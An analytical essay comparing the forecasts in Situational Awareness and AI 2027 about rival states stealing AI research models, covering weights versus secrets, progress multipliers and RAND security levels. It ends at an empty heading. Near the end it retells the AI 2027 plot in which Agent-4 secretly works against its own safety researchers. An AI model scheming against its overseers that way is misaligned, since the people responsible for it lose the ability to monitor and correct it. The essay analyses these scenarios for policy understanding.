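# Theft of internal AI research agents in published forecasts and scenarios

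## What would be stolen, and how its value is measured

An internal research model is an AI model that its developer uses in-house for AI research, either before releasing it or without ever releasing it. The theft of such a model by a rival state is central to several well-known forecasts of advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that such a theft could wipe out the American lead over China. In *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario of the next few years by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, China steals a model named Agent-2 in early 2027 from OpenBrain, the scenario's invented name for the leading American developer. OpenBrain's Chinese rival is called DeepCent.

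Models of this kind now exist at several companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June. In December, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published a curve of how well Anthropic's models compress text after their first stage of training. The charts end with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. A Chinese trade-press report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), notes that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. OpenAI had published its own curve two weeks earlier, with one unreleased model on it.

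Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the making of a frontier model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research. *AI 2027* makes nearly the same division, between research engineering and research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right lessons from them. In that scenario, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at research engineering, but its research taste only matches that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile.

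Anthropic measured AI's role in its own model development in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and documents, and graded them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, its model Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none of it was fully autonomous. These figures deserve some caution because Claude researched how each task gets done and a separate Claude model did the grading. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), before their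 release the two models helped the company's engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

OpenAI similarly says it has reached its goal of building an automated research intern and hopes to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Nearly all such evidence comes from companies that choose what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also stresses this weakness. METR, which has seen more than most outsiders, found that Anthropic develops its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, according to a summary by AP (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the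 company's early-warning threshold for automated research. So developers' documents may understate how far the automation has gone.

### Weights, secrets and everything around the model

A thief inside such a company could take the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with that file and enough compute (chips and time on them) can run the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, describes the gain as immediate, because the thief can run and fine-tune the model without doing any research first.

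A thief could also take algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods and findings that let a developer get more capability from the same computing power. Examples include a better network design, a way of cleaning data at scale, a technique for improving a model after its initial training, and a way to make the finished model cheaper to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these algorithmic insights, and give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who obtained that method before its publication would have had no model to run, but the spy's employer could have used it to improve every language model it trained from then on. The gain depends on what the thief already has, since a method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

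A thief could also take the material around the model, which includes training code, datasets, the practice tasks the model learns from, and the software that lets it act as an agent. Some of this material overlaps with algorithmic secrets, which RAND defines to include agent software but not raw datasets. A training recipe (the data, settings, code and sequence of steps used to make a particular model) fits partly in both categories, and a thief could get it from code, from internal documents or from what its developers know. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain pays billions of dollars for recordings of people solving long tasks, trains Agent-2 almost continuously on a growing set of exercises, and updates the weights every day. A thief who copied only the weights would get one day's version of the model, without the code, data and tasks used to produce the next.

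Weights and secrets also differ in size. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, compares about 2 terabytes of weights with 1 kilobyte of secrets a month. The kilobyte represents a tenth of the most useful 10 kilobytes of information that a developer has produced in the past month. Dean puts the ratio at "around a million", but the two figures give two billion. A kilobyte is about 170 words of English, less than a page. To move 2 terabytes out of a building in a month, a thief would have to transfer roughly 770 kilobytes per second without stopping.

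Weights and secrets are therefore stolen in different ways. Weights are stored on servers in data centres, where a defender can restrict the high-bandwidth connections that lead out. Dean estimates that around 1,000 employees at a leading American developer had fairly broad access to its secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory, so a rival can get them by hiring someone. A $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might also work. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese agencies steal secrets continually on a small scale, but plan to steal the weights in a single large operation. They expect OpenBrain to notice and tighten its security, so they may get only one attempt and have to decide which model to steal.

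Developers do guard secrets of this size. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover.

A model's weights and the methods behind it are not completely separate, though. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to the weights can reveal some of the methods, and the forecasts differ on how much.

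### The progress multiplier

*AI 2027* measures a research model's value by its progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a developer's algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. In the scenario, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, so it makes as much progress in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI. The multiplier rises to 2 with later versions of Agent-1 and to 3 with Agent-2.

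The same scale also measures the value of a theft. According to the scenario, China could raise its research speed by nearly 50% if it stole Agent-1's weights. This assumes that a thief would get the same multiplier from the model as OpenBrain does. But OpenBrain gets its multiplier of 1.5 with its own staff, chips and tools, and a thief's are different. A thief also has its own models by then, so its gain is the difference between what the stolen model adds and what its own models already added.

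The multiplier covers all of algorithmic research, including the time that experiments take to run. A model that writes code ten times faster than a person therefore gives a multiplier below ten if the team must wait just as long for results. The multiplier measures relative speed, not how far research can go. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine that the cost of training a GPT-4-class model has been halving every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times in all before the methods ran into diminishing returns and physical limits.

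Nor is algorithmic research the whole of AI progress. By the scenario's estimate it supplies about half, and the other half comes from added compute, which in this accounting grows at its old pace however clever the research model is. With a multiplier of *m*, total progress then runs at

0.5 × *m* + 0.5 × 1

times its ordinary speed. A tenfold multiplier gives 5 + 0.5 = 5.5, so progress as a whole speeds up only about fivefold. Agent-2's threefold multiplier doubles it, and the original 1.5 adds just a quarter.

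The "half" is a rough figure that can be checked against RAND's numbers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms have increased effective compute about threefold each year, while the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold. Because the two gains multiply, their shares have to be calculated on a logarithmic scale, where algorithms account for about 41% of the total. A tenfold multiplier on algorithmic progress would then speed up overall progress by a factor of 4.7, which is close enough to the scenario's answer.

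The share of AI progress that comes from algorithms may have risen since then. 机器之心 reports, citing Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *AI 2027* had assumed 10^27 for OpenBrain's public model of late 2025. If developers can reach the frontier with that much less compute than the scenario assumed, algorithms may account for more of the progress. At a share of two thirds, a tenfold speedup in algorithmic progress would make total progress seven times as fast, and a stolen research model would be worth correspondingly more.

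### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, 2024) provides the usual scale for rating a developer's protection against model theft, which ranks it by the strongest attacker it can hold off. The table gives the levels with the attackers' resources as Dean lists them.

| Level | Attacker the developer can hold off | Attacker's budget | Length of the operation |
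|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers on untargeted or low-priority attacks | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | Several months |
| SL4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | Up to $10 million | About a year |
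| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion | Several years |

A rival government that wants a research model badly enough belongs in the last row, SL5. From SL4 to SL5, the attacker's budget grows a hundredfold and its team grows from about 100 people to about 1,000.

Authors differ on what it means to hold off an attacker. Dean considers a developer to have reached a level for its weights when it would have a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal them in under two months. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 draft of technical requirements for the top level, requires defenses that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority state operations, which is a much weaker standard. Dean also grades weights and secrets separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later did the same, and they allow that a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on its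 weights and stay at level 2 on its insights. A statement that a company "is at SL3" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether it refers to weights or secrets.

### What a scenario claims

*AI 2027* is the most detailed of the forecasts, and it is easy to misread because a scenario follows only one concrete path out of many. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, asking at each step what would plausibly come next, then discarded the result and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they wrote two different endings from roughly the same premises. The chance that events follow the whole path is tiny, since each added detail, such as the theft of Agent-2 in a particular month, can only lower it. Readers can more usefully test the reasons given for expecting a theft at about that stage and for the effect it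 has.

The title *AI 2027* can also mislead readers about when its authors expected AGI (AI that matches people across the board). In a November 2025 note, they explained that 2027 was their modal year for its arrival, meaning the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. These are compatible because a forecaster can give 2027 a better chance than any other year and still think AGI will more likely than not arrive after it.

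The authors are also less sure of their forecast from 2027 on. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extend existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, AI that speeds up AI research begins to change those trends, and they think it plausible that the advances of 2027 could come up to about five times slower or faster than they describe. The theft happens early in this less certain period. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an even wider range, considering it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows or levels off, continues at its recent rate, or accelerates dramatically because AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

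Forecasters who accept all of these definitions can still disagree about what a theft would do, because they answer four questions differently. Would a state that tried to steal the weights succeed? How much would the stolen model speed up the state's research, given the chips and people the state has? Would the theft give the state the developer's methods, or only the use of one finished model? How long would the gain last before newer models, the state's own or anyone else's, made the stolen one obsolete?

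## The view in Situational Awareness that one theft would end the lead

Before writing *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on a team that studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 after he sent its board a memo about security. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blog essay on his forecasts, repeats this account. The security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, "Lock Down the Labs", describes two ways a rival could end the American lead. It could steal algorithmic secrets while developers are still working out how to build AGI, or steal the weights once they have built it.

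### From a stolen file to a second intelligence explosion

Situational Awareness bases its argument about weights on the fact that a model is only a file. A thief who copies the file has the same model that the developer may have spent years and a fortune building. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine that Nazi Germany had obtained an exact duplicate of every bomb built at Los Alamos.

Situational Awareness says that in 2024, stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model, without the recipe behind it would have done little for China. It doesn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that GPT-4 could answer questions and write short programs but could not work out how to build its own successor. A thief would have had a useful product that went out of date within a year or two, and would still have needed the methods for building the next one.

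A model that can do AI research is different because it can do the work that remains. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an earlier chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner estimates that a leading developer's chips could soon run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred people who do the work today. He expects these automated researchers to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. This is his version of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability in which AI systems improve their successors. In his account, it ends in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

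By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, a rival that steals a copy of the automated researcher just before the intelligence explosion begins could run many copies on the same problems, even if its own models were far behind. He adds in *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on competition with China, that the rival would never have to train an AGI of its own. It would get an intelligence explosion too, and "[a]ny lead the US had would vanish".

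How far this claim applies depends on which model is stolen. Aschenbrenner forecasts that automated engineers with blind spots would first speed up research by 1.5 to 2 times, then systems that automate more than 90% of it would speed it up at least threefold, and full automation would speed it up tenfold or more. Until the last stage, people remain the bottleneck and a thief has to rely on its own, so his claim is about the fully automated researcher. Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, with its multiplier of 3, belongs to the stage before full automation. So did Anthropic's models in August 2026, when the company found that none of its model development was fully autonomous.

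### What the secrets are worth

Aschenbrenner measures secrets in compute. If a method gets the same performance out of a tenth of the training compute, a developer that has the method is as well off as a rival with a cluster ten times larger. He counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and in *From GPT-4 to AGI* he puts the gain from better algorithms at about half an order of magnitude a year. That is a factor of about 3.2, close to RAND's threefold. Over two and four years it compounds to

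10^(0.5 × 2) = 10 and 10^(0.5 × 4) = 100.

Situational Awareness says that secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times more compute, which means American developers would be two to four years ahead in methods if nothing leaked. It also predicts gains from techniques such as letting a model reason step by step or use tools, though these are harder to measure on the same scale.

The yearly rate comes mostly from image recognition, where researchers published nearly everything. Between 2012 and 2021, the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, a standard test, fell by about half an order of magnitude a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found a similar rate for language models up to 2023, with wider error bars. The leading developers had stopped publishing their methods, so Aschenbrenner had to infer the gains for the newest models from falling prices and a few public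 hints.

The upper figure of 100 looks too high. It is the leader's full gain over four years, with nothing subtracted for what the rival discovers itself. If Chinese developers found new methods at half the American rate, the gap after four years would be a factor of 10. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also points out that some of the measured gain comes from better training data, and nobody could memorize a dataset and take it to a rival.

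Still, even a factor of 10 is large by the standards of American policy. Aschenbrenner guessed that export controls on Nvidia's chips made compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese developers. He complained that the United States was accepting large costs to its own investors for that advantage while letting secrets of about the same value leak.

He wanted developers to protect secrets years before weights because secrets become valuable sooner. An AGI's weights do not exist until someone trains it, but the methods for training it come earlier. He believed that developers were finding those methods in 2024, above all ways to keep improving models once the supply of internet text ran out. Once a rival has learned such a method, better security cannot undo the loss. He predicted that the key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months. He also thought that work on protecting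 weights could not wait, since it would require new hardware and differently designed clusters and would probably take years.

Aschenbrenner's historical example is a single measurement that was kept secret. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it could serve in a reactor. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed him not to publish, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. In early 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, got the same measurement wrong. With no published figure to check it against, the German project gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, a mistake that in Aschenbrenner's telling doomed it. He thinks secrets that small can still be kept. People at quantitative trading firms told him they could give away their firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation, yet the firms keep it. Thousands of people at the AI companies had access to the most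 important secrets, but by his estimate only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough.

The sharpest published reply to this part of the chapter is *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a forum post drafted with a lot of help from Claude. It grades the idea that secret methods would give America a durable advantage as the one clear miss among Aschenbrenner's predictions. By mid-2026, according to the post, the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, which anyone could download, were about three to six months behind the best American ones. At Aschenbrenner's own rates, compute and algorithms each add half an order of magnitude a year, so that lag amounts to a factor of roughly 1.8 to 3.2 from both together. Two years of well-kept secrets should have produced a tenfold lead from algorithms alone.

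The small gap between American and Chinese models is less damaging to Aschenbrenner's view than it looks. He expected the secrets to leak and thought leaks were the most likely way for China to stay competitive, so he would predict a small gap if they had leaked. But the gap would also be small if Chinese developers had found the methods themselves, or had trained their models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation. Nobody can tell which of these explains the gap from its size alone.

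A commenter on the post objected that the open models were still too far behind to make an arms race less urgent. The *Scorecard*'s author replied that if a nearly equal model is free to download months later, locking down the labs "buys time, not denial". Aschenbrenner could accept that, since he argues for secrecy largely as a way to buy time.

### Why one or two months would not be enough

Aschenbrenner cares about the length of the lead because he expects the leader to need some of it for safety work. With a lead of one to two years, the United States could take an extra six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were safe, and still finish first. It could also put a large share of its compute into safety research. With a lead of one to two months, it could do neither. The United States and China would race through the most dangerous period, and he expects China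 to skip precautions that a responsible American project would take.

The fear behind this race is military. *The Free World Must Prevail* recalls the Gulf War, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. Superintelligent systems might do decades of military research in a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. *Situational Awareness* suggests that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast enough. The country behind could then be terrified by a two-month lead, even though the country ahead could not spare any of that time for safety.

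Situational Awareness responds to people who say the United States would stay ahead even if everything leaked, because it would be faster in other ways. The essay argues that China may build more. China added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the entire United States has, and the essay expects power to limit the largest clusters more than chips will. China may also be less cautious, in which case having an equal model could be enough for it to win. Even if the United States did come out slightly ahead, its lead would be only one or two months, which the essay considers useless. Russia, Iran and North Korea can steal files too, which the essay gives as a reason for better security whoever wins the race.

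He reasons similarly about security measures that slow research. A 10% slowdown hurts a company that is competing with other American companies, so each company has a reason to delay the measures. But he argues that the country is much better off with an advantage built on research at 90% of full speed than with no advantage.

The answer about construction in Situational Awareness depends on its assessment of Chinese chips. It judged that 7-nanometre chips, which China could already make, would be enough, and that Huawei's were only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money. It acknowledged that nobody knew how many China could produce.

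### What the thief would have to bring

A stolen model does nothing until someone runs it, so Aschenbrenner is assuming several things when he says China could use one "immediately."

A thief needs chips to run the stolen agents. The figure of 100 million researchers assumes fleets of tens of millions of processors. A thief with a hundredth of that could still run the equivalent of a million researchers, but would also have a hundredth of the compute for experiments, which Aschenbrenner calls probably the most important bottleneck. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* objects to his nuclear comparison because states could control the spread of the bomb by controlling uranium-235 and plutonium-239, whereas anyone who has stolen weights can copy them without limit. This is a good objection to his hope of guarding AI as governments guarded the bomb. Unlimited copying also makes a single theft more serious,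 since the owner can never get the file back. But AI still depends on a physical ingredient, because the copies can't run without chips.

The copies also have to run fast. Aschenbrenner estimates that a developer could make them run at about 100 times human speed, up from about 5, by running only a million of them. This requires good software for running the model across many chips, which is one of the secrets that someone who steals only the weights may lack.

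A stolen AI researcher would also lose access to everything it had used at its old company. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner compares GPT-4 to a smart new employee five minutes into the job, who has not read the company's documents or seen its code. He writes that such a person becomes useful after a month, and that models would too if developers found a way to bring them up to speed. A stolen model would have to start again in an unfamiliar company. The thief would have to bring it up to speed only once and could then copy the result, but the model would be learning from the thief's own records, which would be poorer.

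Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to have superb judgement partly because they will have studied every experiment their lab ever ran. An intern at a leading lab told him that a senior colleague kept turning down proposed experiments because he could already predict the results. When a friend asked why tens of thousands of academics contribute so little to progress at the frontier, Aschenbrenner answered partly that they lack the knowledge accumulated inside the labs, so they work on the wrong problems or test their ideas against badly tuned baselines. This suggests that a state that was "way behind" would have some of the same trouble even with stolen agents, though a state only a few months behind, with experienced teams of its own, would have much less.

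Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argues more generally that most expertise is never written down and that some experts could not explain what they do if they tried. This casts doubt on a forecast that depends on models learning to do research. Developers' reports of what their models now do have weakened this objection to automated research, but it still applies to a thief who takes only the weights. It may apply less over time to a thief who also copies the company's files. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that companies are digitizing their know-how so that AI agents can use it, which lets a hacker take more of it.

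Finally, the thief has to want an intelligence explosion. Lohn thinks it is a mistake to assume that China does. He testified that American companies are racing to build the most capable system at almost any cost, while China is trying to spread cheap models that are good enough for most uses. Washington loosened its controls on chips in late 2025, but by the following April China had bought none of the newly permitted ones. Lohn does see growing reasons for theft. The clearest is hacking, because a state that wants to know what an unreleased model can do to its networks has to steal it. A state that stole a model for that purpose might never use it for AI research.

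Aschenbrenner answers that Beijing will change its mind as the systems improve. According to *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, his case for racing ahead does not require a competent China, because if China is clueless about AI, the United States has no reason to slow down. That may be right, but his argument about theft does require a competent China.

### Whether the model could find the secrets again

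Aschenbrenner claims that secrets are worth 10 to 100 times more compute, and that the stolen AI researcher is all China would need. These claims are in tension, because the first implies that a thief with the weights but not the secrets would need 10 to 100 times more compute than the developer to train the next model. They can both be true if the stolen model can rediscover the secrets quickly, and his own numbers imply that it could. The table shows how long closing the gap would take at different research speeds.

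| Speed of algorithmic research | Orders of magnitude a year | To make up a factor of 10 | To make up a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human pace | 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months |
| Three times as fast (research over 90% automated) | 1.5 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Ten times as fast (full automation) | 5 | 2.4 months | 4.8 months |

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a forecast similar to the last row. Its median guess is about six orders of magnitude in the first year after full automation, which would cut the times to two and four months. Both estimates are for an AI company going as fast as it can with its own chips and records, so a thief should expect to take longer.

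The developer would also keep making progress in those months. Right after the theft, both sides have the same automated researcher. If they then work at the same pace, the developer keeps its head start of one or two orders of magnitude, but that now amounts to two to five months instead of two to four years. Without the theft, the developer would have extended its lead by another four and a half orders of magnitude in the first year, assuming the rival kept to the ordinary pace. So the theft helps the thief enormously, but on Aschenbrenner's own figures it shortens the lead to a few months and does not end it. To catch up, China would have to go faster than the developer, by using more compute or taking fewer precautions.

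## The view in AI 2027 that theft narrows the gap without closing it

In *AI 2027*, the theft cuts the gap between China's DeepCent and OpenBrain from about six months to about two. DeepCent then starts to fall further behind, because it has half of OpenBrain's computing power and has to train its next model itself. The theft still shapes the ending, because with a lead of only two months, OpenBrain and the American government hesitate to stop using a model that the company's own researchers distrust.

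### Whether to steal Agent-1 or wait

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's executives have a new reason to worry about security in early 2026, because the theft of Agent-1's weights could speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%. A year earlier, the worst a spy could do was leak algorithmic secrets. The actual gain would be smaller than 50% because Chinese models already speed up that research. Dean puts DeepCent's research speed multiplier at 1.15 in December 2025, and a rise from 1.15 to 1.5 is a gain of about 30%.

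In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimates this as the equivalent of 3 million Nvidia H100 chips, twice as much as a year earlier. Huawei chips account for 800,000 of the additional 1.5 million H100 equivalents, smuggled chips for 450,000 and legal imports for 250,000. The Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI companies into one project under DeepCent, and sends more than 80% of new chips to a single site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

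DeepCent is still about six months behind. The AI Futures Project measures this gap against OpenBrain's internal models, so it is longer than release dates would suggest. In the real world, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 only a month after OpenAI released o1, a comparable model. The group thinks the true gap was wider, because OpenAI presumably had a model about as good as R1 a few months before it released o1.

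In AI 2027, the gap is also growing. China's weaker models give its researchers less help, so its algorithms improve more slowly and its next models are weaker too. More chips would help, but China is at least a year away from having enough to fill the Tianwan site, and a stolen model would help much sooner.

In AI 2027, China's leaders expect to get only one chance to steal the weights. They could use Agent-1 right away, but within months OpenBrain would have a better model behind stronger defences. Waiting could get them that better model, but OpenBrain may improve its security beyond their reach in the meantime. The faster models improve, the more there is to gain by waiting, since a model stolen early goes out of date sooner. They wait and steal Agent-2, which has a multiplier of 3, compared with 2 for the latest version of Agent-1.

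OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research instead of releasing it. About 200 of its researchers and 50 government officials know what the model can do, and some of them are Chinese spies. Nobody else has access to it, so DeepCent can't copy its abilities through distillation.

China's leaders order the theft in February 2027, and it succeeds. OpenBrain notices and tells the White House, which adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The President orders retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage at first.

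### Getting Agent-2 to run on Chinese chips

DeepCent can't use Agent-2 at full strength straight away. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project explains that DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's processing power, spread over a larger number of weaker chips. The chips come from different makers and are hard to connect efficiently. The non-Nvidia chips also can't use CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI code relies on. DeepCent's training code is therefore more complicated, slower and more likely to fail.

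According to the same footnote, DeepCent needs about a month to fix most of this, after which it uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs. The group thinks these problems mostly take effort and testing, so DeepCent can give much of the work to Agent-2 itself. The estimate is easier to believe for Agent-2 than for a weaker model because Agent-2 is strong at engineering. Its mediocre research taste matters less here, since a test soon shows whether a change has helped. However, DeepCent first has to get enough copies running, even inefficiently, to do this work.

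Aschenbrenner's thief might lack the software for running a stolen model quickly. In *AI 2027*, the stolen model helps to write it.

Meanwhile, in March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain make two breakthroughs. One lets a model pass its internal calculations back to itself without first turning them into words. The other repeatedly trains a model to reach quickly the answers that previously took it a lot of computation. The result is Agent-3, which programs better than the best human programmers and raises OpenBrain's multiplier to 4. DeepCent therefore gets Agent-2 working well at about the time Agent-3 replaces it as OpenBrain's best model.

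### How fast each side goes after the theft

Dean gives progress multipliers for both developers through 2027 in the branch of the story where OpenBrain keeps racing. The last column shows DeepCent's multiplier as a share of OpenBrain's.

| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent | DeepCent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 75% |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 40% |
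| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

DeepCent's multiplier rises from 1.5 to 4 over the four months that include the theft. OpenBrain's rises almost as steeply, from 2 to 5, so DeepCent's relative position barely improves. The theft mostly keeps DeepCent from falling far behind while OpenBrain speeds up, though by August DeepCent is falling behind anyway.

The April figure depends on the theft story's central assumption, that the multiplier comes with the weights. Two months after the theft, DeepCent has a multiplier of 4, although it has half of OpenBrain's compute and none of the people who trained Agent-2. *AI 2027* provides some grounds for this. Agent-2 improves with further training, which DeepCent can also do, and DeepCent is bringing together the best researchers in China. But people still have to direct Agent-2's work, because its research taste is weak, and every OpenBrain researcher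 in effect manages a team of AIs. If DeepCent's managers know less about what OpenBrain has already tried, they will get less done with the same AIs.

Equal multipliers also wouldn't mean equal progress. A multiplier compares a developer's pace with its own pace without AI, and that baseline is slower for a developer with half the compute because it can run fewer experiments.

In August, DeepCent is progressing at half of OpenBrain's pace, which AI 2027 says is "mainly due to the compute deficit". Yet this deficit has not changed much since the theft. In February, OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute. In August, it has 20% of the world's total, compared with 10% for all of China. The AI Futures Project adds in a footnote that DeepCent uses about three quarters of the Chinese total, which would give it about three eighths of OpenBrain's compute. Even that can't easily explain why DeepCent's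 multiplier drops from 80% of OpenBrain's to 40% between April and August. A more obvious reason is that OpenBrain has had months to improve Agent-3, while DeepCent is still building on Agent-2. The compute deficit may explain this too, since DeepCent would need a lot of compute to train its own Agent-3.

The two-month lag is consistent with the multipliers, since OpenBrain reaches 10 in June and DeepCent in August. OpenBrain's American competitors, which don't steal its models, offer a rough comparison. In July they release models that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, which puts them about six months behind, though their in-house models may be somewhat better. DeepCent was about as far behind at the start of the year, so theft and spying together seem to have gained it around four months.

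In AI 2027, DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain in December 2026, before the theft, and two months behind in August 2027, but the amount of research between them roughly triples because OpenBrain is progressing much faster. In the six months before December 2026, OpenBrain's multiplier is just under 2, so the company makes about 11 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress. In the two months before August 2027, the multiplier climbs from 10 to 25, and the company makes nearly three years' worth.

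The theft also provokes retaliation, and both sides sabotage each other's projects more aggressively afterward. In Dean's figures for December 2027, American attacks slow DeepCent by 40%, while Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain by 5%. Without the American attacks, DeepCent's multiplier that month would be about 333 instead of 200, which is still only a third of OpenBrain's.

### What China gets from its spies

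Agent-2 gave OpenBrain a multiplier of 3 when the model was new, and DeepCent reaches 10 by August. The increase from 3 to 10 must come from DeepCent's further work on the model and from what its spies report.

In *AI 2027*, know-how reaches China separately from the weights. Dean estimates that in December 2026, about 2,000 OpenBrain employees have good access to its recent secrets and 20 of them are passing secrets to China. OpenBrain then sharply restricts access, and it needs fewer people as AI does more of the research. By April, 3 of the 300 employees who have this access are leaking, and by August, 1 of 200. Tighter security keeps Agent-3's weights out of China's reach, but a method can be short enough to explain in conversation. Before American investigators catch the last spy in August, China learns what Agent-3 can do, how OpenBrain designed it and what the company plans for Agent-4.

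Those designs may help DeepCent as much by then as the stolen weights. They describe the step OpenBrain took after Agent-2, which DeepCent would otherwise have to discover for itself, with less compute and a weaker model. *AI 2027* does not estimate how fast DeepCent would be with only the weights or only the secrets. If OpenBrain had caught all the spies in February, DeepCent would still have had Agent-2, but the gap in August would probably have been longer than two months.

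Once the last spy is gone, DeepCent has to train its own models. New American export controls also make the gap more likely to grow. Some Chinese officials want to try another theft, and others want to move against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of American AI chips. The Chinese government also proposes arms control talks, but the United States isn't interested.

In *AI 2027*, Russia's spies regularly steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but these aren't very useful to Russia because it has no notable AGI project. A method that makes training ten times as efficient would let a country with a large cluster train a much better model, but a country without one may still be unable to train anything close to the frontier. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 and fails. A successful theft could be a serious danger if the stolen model is a good hacker, but Russia would also need the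 chips to join the research race.

### What OpenBrain does with a two-month lead

In September, OpenBrain has a new model, Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. Its safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against them and ask the company to stop using it. The evidence is circumstantial, and the company's leaders are reluctant to pause with DeepCent two months behind. In October, a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and *AI 2027* splits into its two endings.

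In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. By November, DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders advise against it because they are winning, and the President agrees. The Americans think it is too risky to stop when DeepCent is close and see no reason to stop once it falls back, which casts some doubt on the idea that a longer lead would have made them more careful.

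In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain spends October training a model that is easier to monitor but less capable than Agent-4. By December the United States and China have models of about the same ability, the switch having used up OpenBrain's two-month lead. With its earlier six-month lead, OpenBrain could have made the same switch and probably stayed ahead.

OpenBrain gets its lead back by adding compute. The President makes its five leading American competitors sell it most of their compute, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. By February 2028 OpenBrain has a multiplier of 200 and DeepCent has 150, partly because American sabotage is slowing the Chinese project. AIs do all the research on both sides by then, so brilliant people can no longer make up for DeepCent having fewer chips.

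### A stolen model that teaches the thief

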